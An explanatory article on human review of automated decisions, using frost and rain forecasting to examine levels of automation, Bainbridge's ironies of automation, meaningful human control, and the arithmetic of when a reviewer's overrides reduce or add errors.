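# Human review of automated decisions: how much control to give to computers

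## Degrees of machine control, and how a weather forecast is made

In human review of automated decisions, a person checks, adjusts or vetoes what a computer produces. Radiologists do this when they read scans that software has already marked, and programmers do it when they approve commands that an AI agent has prepared. European law requires it for some decisions about people. The reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes, and sometimes does, but at other times approves everything or changes good answers into worse ones. Much seems to depend on the degree of autonomy, meaning how much of a task the machine does without a person, from gathering information to acting on it.

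Weather forecasters have faced this problem for longer than most. They have used competing computer models for decades, and by the next day they know which forecast was closest to the actual weather.

Suppose a weather service has to publish tonight's minimum temperature for a town that may get frost. The service can give the computer more or less control, and may well publish the same number, −1 °C, in each case. With the least control, the computer only advises, and a forecaster looks at the output of several models and writes down the number. With more, the computer fills in the number, and the forecaster corrects it or leaves it alone before sending it out. With more still, the number goes out automatically at four in the afternoon unless a forecaster intervenes first. With the most, the computer publishes the number and nobody checks it.

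A forecaster is *in the loop* when the computer only advises or drafts, and nothing takes effect until a person decides or approves. A forecaster is *on the loop* when they monitor the computer and its figure goes out unless someone intervenes. People are *out of the loop* when the figure goes out without anyone looking at it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by whether there would be an output if the person did nothing. With a person in the loop, the process waits for them to act, while with a person on the loop, it runs anyway but they can redirect it. By this test, a forecaster who clicks "approve" every afternoon without reading the forecast is still in the loop. The label describes only the person's causal role, not whether they could notice a wrong figure and change it.

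A person in the loop can also do a little or a lot. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the person as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for an outside source that a program consults at certain points. They count the consultations that can change the result. With none, the person can only let the program finish or stop it. With exactly one, at the end, the person picks the output, as a driver picks one of several routes on a navigation screen. With many, the person and the program pass the work back and forth. In forecasting, the first case would be accepting or refusing a finished map, the second choosing among five models, and the third choosing a model, adjusting it, looking at new satellite images and adjusting it again. Chiodo and colleagues class the first case as "on the loop". Baum and Laux would class it as in the loop whenever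 nothing is issued without the person's approval, and their distinction is easier to apply.

### The ten-level scale and its revision

The best-known attempt to grade autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Robots that could do such work unaided did not exist, so the practical question was how an operator at the surface and a computer should split it. People at the time tended to speak of systems as either automated or not, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, presents the scale as an answer to that habit. The original table ran to three pages. Later authors usually reproduce a shortened version, which fits the frost forecast like this:

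| Level | What the computer does | The frost forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The forecaster works from readings and a hand-drawn chart |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists the temperature from every model |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the three likeliest |
| 4 | Suggests one | It proposes −1 °C |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It publishes −1 °C after a click |
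| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It publishes at four o'clock unless the forecaster objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It publishes and sends the forecaster a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It publishes and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the case | It publishes and reports a few nights |
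| 10 | Decides and acts alone | It publishes, with no report to anyone |

The scale has no level for editing a draft, which is a large part of what American forecasters now do and falls awkwardly between levels 4 and 5. A bigger problem, which Baum and Laux point out, is that the scale counts the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, although it changes the kind of role the person has. If a forecaster is busy with a thunderstorm elsewhere, a frost forecast is delayed at level 5 but goes out anyway at level 6.

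Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the 1978 table in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each function gets its own level of automation. The revision was more ambitious than the 1978 table, since they offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far.

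The frost forecast shows why a single number for the whole task is misleading. In an invented example, a forecast office has levels of 10 for gathering readings, 8 for analysing them, 4 for choosing the figure and 2 for issuing it by hand, which average 6. A fruit grower reads thermometers in the orchard (2), works out the rate of cooling with a little help from a spreadsheet (2) and types in the result. A controller then decides whether to start the wind machines (10) and starts them (10). These levels also average 6, yet the controller can start the machines whether or not the grower agrees, while the office's forecast goes out only if the forecaster sends it. One person can also be in the loop for frost warnings and on the loop for routine hourly temperatures during the same shift.

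### Whether the levels predict anything

Critics accept that the levels describe arrangements well enough, but argue that knowing the level tells a designer little about how people will perform. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* re-examined the main evidence that levels predict performance, a 2014 analysis of 18 studies by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. That analysis had found that more automation helped people while the machine worked but hurt them more when it failed. Only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning considered those four alongside their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators. Most of the correlations between level and performance were zero, and the rest were in different directions.

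They also cite several airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a single ranking from less to more automation. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning attempts to define levels and preferred a framework that sets out which mental tasks go to the person and which to the computer.

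Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, after Jamieson and Skraaning had published the nuclear experiment in full. Their paper, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation), defended the pattern from the 18 studies, which they call the lumberjack effect after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They noted that in the nuclear simulator a valve in the plant failed while the computerised procedures, which were supposed to be the automation, kept working. The experiment therefore didn't show what happens when the automation itself fails. It also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did fit the pattern. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their 18 studies included few real operators, and they called the question open for complex workplaces.

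That reply is enough to keep the hypothesis about failures, at least for now, but it gives less support to the idea of looking up the right level in a table. Sheridan had rejected that use anyway; Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as explaining that the levels were never "a prescription for designing automation". EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that in the 2018 debate he doubted that dividing work between people and machines could become a science at all. Others wanted to keep the levels in a smaller role. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, lists a proposal by the engineer Mica Endsley to treat the level as one variable among many, alongside others such as interface design. The levels work well enough as a vocabulary when applied function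 by function, but they are a weak source of predictions.

### From observations to guidance

A forecast starts with observations from ground stations, balloons, radar and satellites. Software throws out readings that look wrong, fills the gaps between stations and merges the result with a recent model forecast for the same moment, which serves as a first guess. This produces a complete picture of the current atmosphere, called the *initial conditions*. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, describe these steps as mostly automatic and say that people would struggle to check so much data by hand. In the terms of the 2000 revision, computers already did most of the gathering before the newest AI models arrived.

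A *physics-based model* takes the initial conditions and solves the equations of the atmosphere forward in time, usually on a grid, which requires a supercomputer. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than the grid spacing, such as a single thunderstorm in a coarse model. Models with a spacing of about 4 km or less can compute storms directly, and their output can look very much like a real radar image. Stuart and colleagues warn that this realism can lull a forecaster into taking the image for fact.

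An *AI weather model* also begins with initial conditions, but it uses patterns learned from past weather instead of solving the equations. Its developers train it on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of the world's weather over several decades, and it learns how pressure, wind, temperature and other variables tend to develop together. Once trained, it runs much faster than a physics-based model. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) describes how the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) tested such models from Google DeepMind, the US weather agency NOAA and the European forecasting centre ECMWF during the 2025 season. As forecasters gained experience that year, they began to use the output as *guidance*, the general term for computer output that forecasters consider when making the official forecast. But Hogsett says that forecasters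 need to understand why an AI model produced its answer as well as what the answer is, and that research on this is still under way. A forecaster who cannot tell why a model predicts frost has less information for deciding whether to overrule it.

Forecasts from different models differ for several reasons. Observations are sparse over oceans and never exact, so two centres start from slightly different estimates of the atmosphere, and these differences grow over the following days. Physics-based models use different grids and different formulas for clouds, rain and the ground. AI weather models differ in what they learned and from which data, and they may do badly on an extreme event that is rare in the past record. On a still, clear night, one model may predict that a thin layer of cloud will stay over the town and another that it will clear, and that alone can change the forecast minimum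 temperature by several degrees.

Forecasting centres use the disagreement to estimate how uncertain a forecast is. They produce an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from varied starting conditions or from several models, and a wider spread indicates more uncertainty. If 30 of 40 forecasts fall below freezing, the raw chance of frost is 75%. Stuart and colleagues caution that most ensembles need calibration before such a figure matches how often frost occurs. Fast AI models may soon allow ensembles of thousands of forecasts.

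Then comes statistical correction. Many models have habits, and a model that has run 2 °C too warm in a certain valley on clear winter nights will probably do so again. Since the 1970s forecasters have had *model output statistics*, which in a simple version is an equation of the form

observed minimum ≈ a + b × (model temperature) + c × (model wind speed),

with a, b and c estimated from past forecasts and the readings that followed. Newer versions use machine learning in place of the equation. The correction removes a steady lean, but it cannot do much about a model that is too warm one night and too cold the next.

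Averaging helps with that remainder. A *consensus aid* is an automatic average of several models, sometimes weighted and corrected by their past errors. The US National Weather Service produces one for general forecasting, the National Blend of Models. The arithmetic behind these aids is simple. Suppose n models have errors of the same typical size σ, with no steady lean, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The typical error of their plain average is then

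σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ).

If two models each miss by 2 °C, their average misses by about 1.4 °C when their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 1.7 °C when ρ is 0.5, and the full 2 °C when their errors always match. Adding models helps only up to a point. With ρ at 0.5, even a hundred models leave an error of about 1.4 °C. A new kind of model can therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than the old ones, as long as its errors occur on different nights. Hogsett makes this case for AI weather models, whose errors differ in type from those of physics-based models, and calls their guidance independent. That description is probably a little generous, because both kinds depend on initial conditions, and if a front is in the wrong place at the start, both can carry the mistake forward.

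### The forecaster's part

In a US forecast office, the forecaster works in a program called the Graphical Forecast Editor, which holds the forecast as a map of small squares. The forecaster chooses which model or blend of models fills the squares, then changes some of them with editing tools, for instance by lowering the temperature on valley floors by two degrees. The office issues the result as the *official forecast*. In this arrangement the computer drafts and a person edits, and Stuart and colleagues ask whether editing an automated forecast is really forecasting. They think a person has the best chance of improving the forecast in unusual weather and for the next few hours, when new satellite and radar images may show that a model started from a poor picture of the atmosphere. They also expected that as automated guidance improved, forecasters would edit less, until they edited only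 the forecasts of high-impact events.

Private companies have given computers more control. The Weather Channel uses a design called "Human Over the Loop", in which forecasts come from a database by default. Forecasters can draw shapes on a map and attach instructions, such as a filter on the rain inside the shape. The system applies these instructions when someone requests a forecast. The forecasters are on the loop, because the forecast still goes out if they draw nothing.

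### What makes forecasting a good test

An office that forecasts the minimum temperature for 20 towns each day makes 7,300 such forecasts a year, enough to tell a real improvement from luck. The outcome is known by morning. The computer's forecast, called the guidance, is also on file, so anyone can compare both it and the official forecast with the thermometer reading and see whether the person's change helped.

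Few other fields offer all of this. When a judge detains a defendant whom a computer rated as safe to release, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. A forecaster's choice has no effect on the temperature, so one night's reading is enough to check both the computer's forecast and the forecaster's.

The records have weaknesses. Checking American forecast maps requires a value for every square, including those without a thermometer, and the service takes these values from automatic analyses of the observations. The same analyses also train and correct the National Blend of Models, according to Stuart and colleagues. If an analysis is wrong about a valley, the blend has been trained on the error, and a forecaster who knows the valley better may get a worse score for a more accurate forecast. These scores also measure only accuracy. The meteorologist Allan Murphy argued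 in 1993 that forecasts have no value in themselves and gain it by influencing people's decisions. A temperature score does not count the help a forecaster gives by phoning a road crew to explain that frost will probably come before midnight.

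## When a person's review can improve the result

*Meaningful review* is review by someone who can notice a wrong output and change the outcome. The reviewer needs competence, time, some information that the machine lacks or has misused, authority over the result, and a reason to use that authority. For example, whether we can expect a forecaster's change to a frost forecast to improve it depends on these conditions. The next morning's temperature shows whether it did.

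*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports another, overlapping list by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power (a means of intervening), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and deal with it), self-control (they aren't exhausted or drunk, for instance) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). The list doesn't include time as a separate item, though time limits how far a reviewer can use the rest.

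### How more autonomy removes the conditions

Competence here means being able to recognise a wrong output, which can take less skill than producing a right one. A trainee who could not forecast the valley's minimum temperature can still see that a model has put cloud over the town when the satellite image shows clear sky. Replacing the wrong figure is harder. Chiodo and colleagues found that none of the published design patterns they looked at for keeping a person in a running AI system provides for abandoning the task. The person has to correct the output, and so has to be about as capable as the machine. As software chooses the figure on more nights, forecasters get less practice at choosing it themselves, and they will probably lose the ability to replace a wrong figure before they lose the ability to recognise one.

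Autonomy reduces the time for review because a machine can produce more than a person can read and can act before a person can react. Faas and colleagues deliberately created the first problem in workshops where psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Baum and Laux illustrate the second problem with a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can correct it in the moment, so a person's influence comes earlier, through settings such as the distance at which the brakes engage.

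In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger 2001), J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger criticised the habit of picking the better of two forecasts and discarding the other. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always holds some useful independent information. It may use variables that the other forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. A weather forecaster can add either kind of information to a computer model's forecast, by looking at a satellite image newer than the model run or by knowing that cold air drains into a particular valley faster than the model's formulas imply.

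Both kinds become scarcer when the machine also gathers and analyses the data, because the forecaster then sees mostly what the machine displays. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a system from people who form it through the system. A radiologist who reads the scan and the patient's history judges alongside the system. A surgeon who sees the organs through a computer-generated overlay judges through it, and is less useful as an independent check on the overlay.

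How much a reviewer can improve a result depends on their authority over it. A forecaster who may edit the figure can correct it, while one who may only accept or reject it has to choose between a bad forecast and none. Chiodo and colleagues expect people who can only accept or reject to be especially prone to fatigue, lack of courage and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of an alert, over other evidence). If the forecaster hears about the figure only after it has gone out, a correction may reach the fruit grower too late to be useful.

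The last condition is that reviewers have a reason to use their authority, and Faas and colleagues think designers have neglected it. If a machine is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who checks everything finds no error in 99 of those checks. If the office also blames forecasters more for a bad override than for a bad figure they left alone, approving the machine's figure is safer for them.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the reviewer may start *rubber-stamping*, or approving the machine's outputs without assessing them. A long run of approvals in the log could come from a reviewer who can't recognize errors, has no time, has no information beyond what the machine used, is afraid to object or doesn't care. The log would look the same if the machine had been right every time.

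### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation undermines the people who supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

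1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest. That is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already gone wrong, yet manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of monitoring, the expert may handle the plant like a beginner, and may not know whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.
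3. Finding the fault requires knowledge of the process, which people acquire and keep by using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, but their successors never did.
4. A good decision also depends on a sense of what the plant is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over in order to build it up. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm acts without it.
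5. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens, a limit that psychologists had measured. Alarms therefore have to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log is no cure, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
6. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more factors and does so faster, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is a doubtful standard for this one. Bainbridge calls the monitor's job "an impossible task".

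She concludes that automation gives people work that only someone actively running the process could do well. The plants that fail least may therefore need to spend the most on training, because their operators learn the least from routine work.

The sixth premise is the easiest to attack because it treats checking a decision as about as hard as making it, when checking is often much easier, as with the trainee and the satellite image. A person who is worse than the machine on average can also catch some of its mistakes, provided that they make their own mistakes in other cases. The arithmetic below depends on this. Catching the machine's errors can therefore be impossible or fairly simple, depending on whether the errors leave signs that a person can see.

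The other premises are stronger, but they depend on operators being rushed and out of practice. Bainbridge wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. She also proposed ways to keep operators in practice, such as letting them run the process by hand briefly in each shift or giving them a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, but it can teach general strategies for unfamiliar situations. Her argument is therefore strongest for a fast process that rarely fails, and weaker for a frost forecast due in three hours, in an office that makes one every day. It would be stronger for forecasters who had spent years editing forecasts only for major storms.

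She recommended that if people are to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. This has become harder to do with AI weather models, which are fast and hard to explain.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have approached the same problem as a question of responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but did not agree on what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two necessary conditions for it. They start by observing that a person can be in the loop and still control very little, as when their whole job is to press a button when a light comes on.

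They call the first condition *tracking*. A system has to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Past success doesn't establish this, because the test is what the system would do in different circumstances. Their example is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies perfectly by looking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a program that forecasts frost every night would have a perfect record in a cold enough January without tracking anything. The test also applies to reviewers. If the forecaster would have approved the proposed minimum even if a software fault had made it +20 °C, the approval doesn't track anything either.

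The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training.

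Neither condition requires a person to review each decision. A driverless vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if planners give it a separate lane. The conditions also do not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage satisfies both and is therefore to blame.

One objection to tracking is that it doesn't specify whose reasons count. A fruit grower wants a warning whenever frost is possible, while a road authority that sends out gritting lorries at every warning wants fewer false alarms. The forecaster may, less respectably, want to avoid blame. A system that followed any of these reasons would be responding to human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must decide which people and which reasons are relevant before anyone can apply the condition. Tracking is therefore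 more useful for stating a moral disagreement precisely than for testing control, a limitation that matters much more for weapons than for frost warnings.

Tracing has a different difficulty. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is a trade-off between understanding a result and assigning responsibility for it. When a person and a program pass work back and forth many times, each exchange reveals something about how the result came about, but the many small contributions make it harder to say who caused it. When the person acts only once, at the end, responsibility is easy to assign, but the process before that point stays opaque. If they are right, a designer who improves one half of the tracing condition tends to weaken the other. The condition can still be met, since it requires only one person with sufficient understanding, but meeting it is difficult in complicated systems.

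### The arithmetic of yes-or-no decisions

A system can meet both conditions and still make more mistakes with a reviewer than without one. Suppose a machine decides every night whether to issue a frost warning, and errs at a rate *e*. A reviewer looks at each decision, corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f.

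The first part is the machine's errors that the reviewer missed, and the second is the errors that the reviewer introduced. Review lowers the error rate only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

This condition is hard to meet when the machine is accurate, because there are few errors to correct and many correct outputs to overturn by mistake. The table shows the results for 10,000 decisions when a reviewer corrects 60% of errors (c = 0.6) and overturns 2% of correct outputs (f = 0.02).

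| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 180 | 5.8% | 77% |
| 5% | 300 | 190 | 3.9% | 61% |
| 3% | 180 | 194 | 3.1% | 48% |
| 1% | 60 | 198 | 2.4% | 23% |

The same reviewer, performing equally well with each machine, nearly halves the errors of the least accurate one and more than doubles those of the most accurate. Review reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above f / (c + f), where c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. Here that threshold is about 3.2%. To improve the results of the machine with a 1% error rate, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 1 in 165 of its correct outputs.

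The last column gives a simpler way to apply the rule. In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the *overrides* (cases in which the person replaced the machine's output) were right. An office that records both the machine's output and the person's decision, and learns the outcomes, can count how many overrides were right without estimating c or f.

A reviewer who approves everything has c = 0 and f = 0 and leaves the error rate unchanged. One who overrides at random, so that c equals f, helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. One who ignores the machine and decides every case afresh replaces the machine's error rate with their own. Reviewers who make more errors than the machine can improve its results only by being selective and intervening where it is likely to be wrong. An office can do some of this selection for them by sending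 them only the doubtful cases.

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that the machine's errors are missed frosts, the reviewer's errors are needless warnings, and a missed frost costs L times as much as a needless warning. Review now pays if

L × e × c > (1 − e) × f.

For the 1% machine this means L > 0.0198 / 0.006, or 3.3. A grower who would lose the year's blossom to a missed frost, but only a night's heating fuel to a needless warning, should want the reviewer even though the reviewer more than doubles the number of mistakes. But if the reviewer's mistakes are wrongly cancelled warnings, they add missed frosts, the more expensive error, and the grower is better off without the reviewer.

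The value of c is also easy to overestimate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the problem for software that AI models write and other AI models test. If b is the chance that the maker errs on a given case and t is the chance that the checker misses the error, the share of cases in which an error escapes both is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for the reviewer. In an invented example, half of all nights are easy and half are hard. The machine errs on 2% of easy nights and 18% of hard ones, an average of 10%. The reviewer misses 10% of the errors on easy nights and 70% on hard ones, an average of 40%. Because most of the machine's errors occur on hard nights, uncaught errors remain on 6.4% of all nights, and c is 0.36. Multiplying the two averages would give only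 4%, and c would be 0.6. With f still at 2%, the error rate after review is 8.2% instead of 5.8%.

People who work independently can also make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. A reviewer who reads the computer's decision before forming a view is even less independent.

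Ghanem proposes to measure the overlap by planting errors independently of the machine. A supervisor then compares the share of planted errors that the reviewer misses with the share missed among the machine's own errors. In the example, the reviewer misses 40% of planted errors, which are spread evenly over the nights, and 64% of the machine's own. A test on planted errors alone would overstate how many of the machine's errors the reviewer catches. Planting errors also has a drawback. Bainbridge warned that if managers artificially raise a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting it.

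Improving the machine can therefore make human review less useful. There are fewer errors to catch, and if developers have removed mainly the obvious ones, a person is least likely to catch those that remain.

### The arithmetic of numerical forecasts

Two numerical forecasts, unlike two yes-or-no decisions, can be combined into one that lies between them. Suppose a model and a forecaster each predict when the temperature in an orchard will fall to freezing. The model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is 40 minutes and the forecaster's is 50, and neither tends to predict too early or too late. Bates and Granger asked how much weight to give each forecast, rather than choosing the better one, which here would mean ignoring the forecaster.

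Let σ₁ be the model's typical error, σ₂ the forecaster's, ρ the correlation between their errors, and *w* the weight on the forecaster, which leaves 1 − w for the model. The error of the combined forecast is (1 − w) times the model's error plus w times the forecaster's. Its average square is

(1 − w)² σ₁² + w² σ₂² + 2w(1 − w) ρ σ₁ σ₂.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, which gives the best weight:

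w = (σ₁² − ρ σ₁ σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρ σ₁ σ₂).

With a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 1,600 − 1,000 = 600 and the denominator is 1,600 + 2,500 − 2,000 = 2,100, so the forecaster should have about 29% of the weight. If the model predicts freezing at 2:00 and the forecaster predicts 1:00, the best combined forecast is about 1:43. An ordinary override, in which the forecaster replaces the model's time with their own, would move the forecast a full hour earlier, much more than the best adjustment of about 17 minutes.

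| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the forecaster | Typical error with the best weight | Typical error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 31 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 0.5 | 29% | 38 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0% | 40 minutes | 43 minutes |

At a correlation of 0.8, the forecaster adds nothing. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues explain in *The forecast combination puzzle* that both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger, which here is 40/50. Above that point, the formula gives the forecaster a negative weight, so the best forecast moves away from the forecaster's view. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* point out that two equally accurate forecasts each get half the weight, whatever their correlation.

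A less accurate forecaster can improve the combined forecast more than a better one if their errors are unrelated to the model's. A forecaster with a 50-minute error unrelated to the model's brings the combined error down to 31 minutes. A more accurate forecaster, with a 40-minute error that has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, brings it down only to about 35. This is a reason to have forecasters write down a time before they look at the model's forecast. Doing so might improve the combined forecast even if it makes their own forecasts less accurate.

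The formula needs the true error sizes and correlation, but an office has only estimates from past nights. Claeskens and colleagues show that uncertainty in the weights adds error, so a combination with estimated "best" weights can be less accurate than a plain average or even one of the original forecasts. In the frost example with a correlation of 0.5, the plain average is more accurate if the estimated weight typically misses the true one by more than about 21 percentage points. A record of roughly 15 unrelated nights is enough to estimate the weight more closely than that. A forecast office collects such a record in weeks, but many other organisations that use human review never learn enough outcomes to set a weight.

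Combining many forecasts means estimating more weights, and a plain average becomes hard to beat. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) found this repeatedly in *Forecast combinations*, their review of more than 50 years of research on combining forecasts. In the M4 forecasting competition, for instance, a plain average of several methods came third on the yearly series.

### What the formulas leave out

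Both calculations handle rare disasters poorly. Suppose one machine decision in 10,000 would be a catastrophe, and the reviewer still overturns 2% of correct outputs. That is about 200 wrong overrides for each catastrophe. If the reviewer would catch 60% of catastrophes, review is worthwhile once a catastrophe does more harm than about 333 wrong overrides. If the reviewer would catch only 10%, the figure is 2,000. Nobody can tell which catch rate is right from records that contain one such event or none. The weighting formula has a related problem. It minimises squared error, so it treats a forecast that is an hour late the same as one that is an hour early, although the late one is far worse for the grower. Wang and colleagues cite work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on such differences in harm, and on whether the errors are skewed.

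Accountability is missing too. A reviewer who approves everything doesn't change the error rate, and Chiodo and colleagues warn that such a person can end up protecting a faulty system by taking the blame for it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human achieves. Yet a reviewer who has no effect on the error rate may still be worth having if they can explain a decision, hear an objection and answer for the outcome. Ghanem accepts that other machines can do some of the independent checking, but would still have people decide what the system is supposed to do, be accountable for it, and stop it as a last resort. The law sets its own tests for when a person's involvement counts.

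Some people also believe that humans should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report this view about life-and-death decisions and name the Holy See among those who have stated it. On this view, a machine decision is an affront to the dignity of the person it concerns. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology disagrees about weapons and argues that militaries may permissibly use some that select and engage targets with no human input at the time. Temperature forecasts raise no such question, so although they are a clean test of accuracy, they are a poor guide to which decisions humans should make.

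Finally, the same person's c and f can vary with workload. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that operators with little to do let the computer make most of the assignments, but overrode it much more often under heavy load. She also cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Suppose a machine errs 5% of the time. On a quiet day the reviewer corrects 60% of its errors and overturns 2% of its correct outputs, which lowers the error rate to 3.9%. On a busy day the reviewer corrects 30% and overturns 5%, which raises the error rate to about 8.3%. An office that measured its reviewers only on quiet days would miss this increase.

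## Rain and temperature forecasts: the scores of forecasters and models

In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared the official forecasts of a US national forecasting centre with the guidance available to its forecasters. All seven authors worked at the centre. The forecasters were usually more accurate than individual models, but not more accurate than the best automatic combination of models.

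### Scoring a rain forecast

The centre's forecasters draw lines around the areas where they expect a given amount of rain, and software turns the drawing into a grid of squares 32 km across. For each square, the forecast either calls for at least an inch of rain in 24 hours or doesn't. The *threat score* is

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Suppose the forecast puts at least an inch of rain in 100 squares, and at least an inch falls in 90 squares, 50 of them among the 100 forecast. That makes 50 hits, 40 misses and 50 false alarms, so the score is 50/140, or 0.36. The score ignores squares where the forecast correctly had less than an inch. Most places get less than an inch on most days, so if those squares counted, someone who never forecast heavy rain would score very well.

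The score heavily penalizes errors in position. A forecaster who predicts a storm of the right size but puts it too far east gets false alarms where the rain didn't fall and misses where it did. If the two areas don't overlap, the score is zero, the same as for a forecaster who predicted no rain.

### The same forecasters against different machines

| Forecast | Opponent | Result for the forecasters |
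|---|---|---|
| An inch of rain, day 1 | Two American physics-based models (NAM and GFS) | 20–40% higher threat score |
| An inch of rain, day 1 | The European centre's physics-based model | 5–15% higher |
| An inch of rain, days 1 and 3 | Bias-corrected ensemble | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature, days 3, 5 and 7 | Model output statistics from the GFS | 4–5% smaller error |
| Maximum temperature, days 5 to 7 | Average of the European ensemble, bias-corrected | Significantly larger error |

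The forecasters kept their lead over the two American models for two decades, even as the models improved. The GFS's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, and Novak and colleagues estimated that it would need about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier study had put the gap at 14 years in 2001. But the forecasters' scores rose largely because the models got better. From 1993 to 2012, the forecasters' yearly scores correlated at 0.91 with the NAM's and 0.88 with the GFS's.

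The forecasters had some advantages over the individual models. Their forecast came out three to seven hours after the models' output, so they could use newer observations. The models also tended to predict an inch of rain over too small an area, a consistent bias that forecasters could correct. To remove this advantage, Novak and colleagues kept the pattern of each forecast but rescaled its amounts to match the observed rainfall. The forecasters still beat the GFS and the European model in 2011 and 2012.

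The *bias-corrected ensemble*, a consensus aid, was harder to beat. It relies on a smooth average of many forecasts where the models disagree and on three detailed models where they agree, then adjusts the forecast amounts for past errors and the effect of mountains. In 2012 it matched the forecasters, although it was ready about an hour before their deadline for day 1 and nearly four hours before the one for day 3. Its developers contributed to this success by reviewing its scores and revising its settings about every six weeks.

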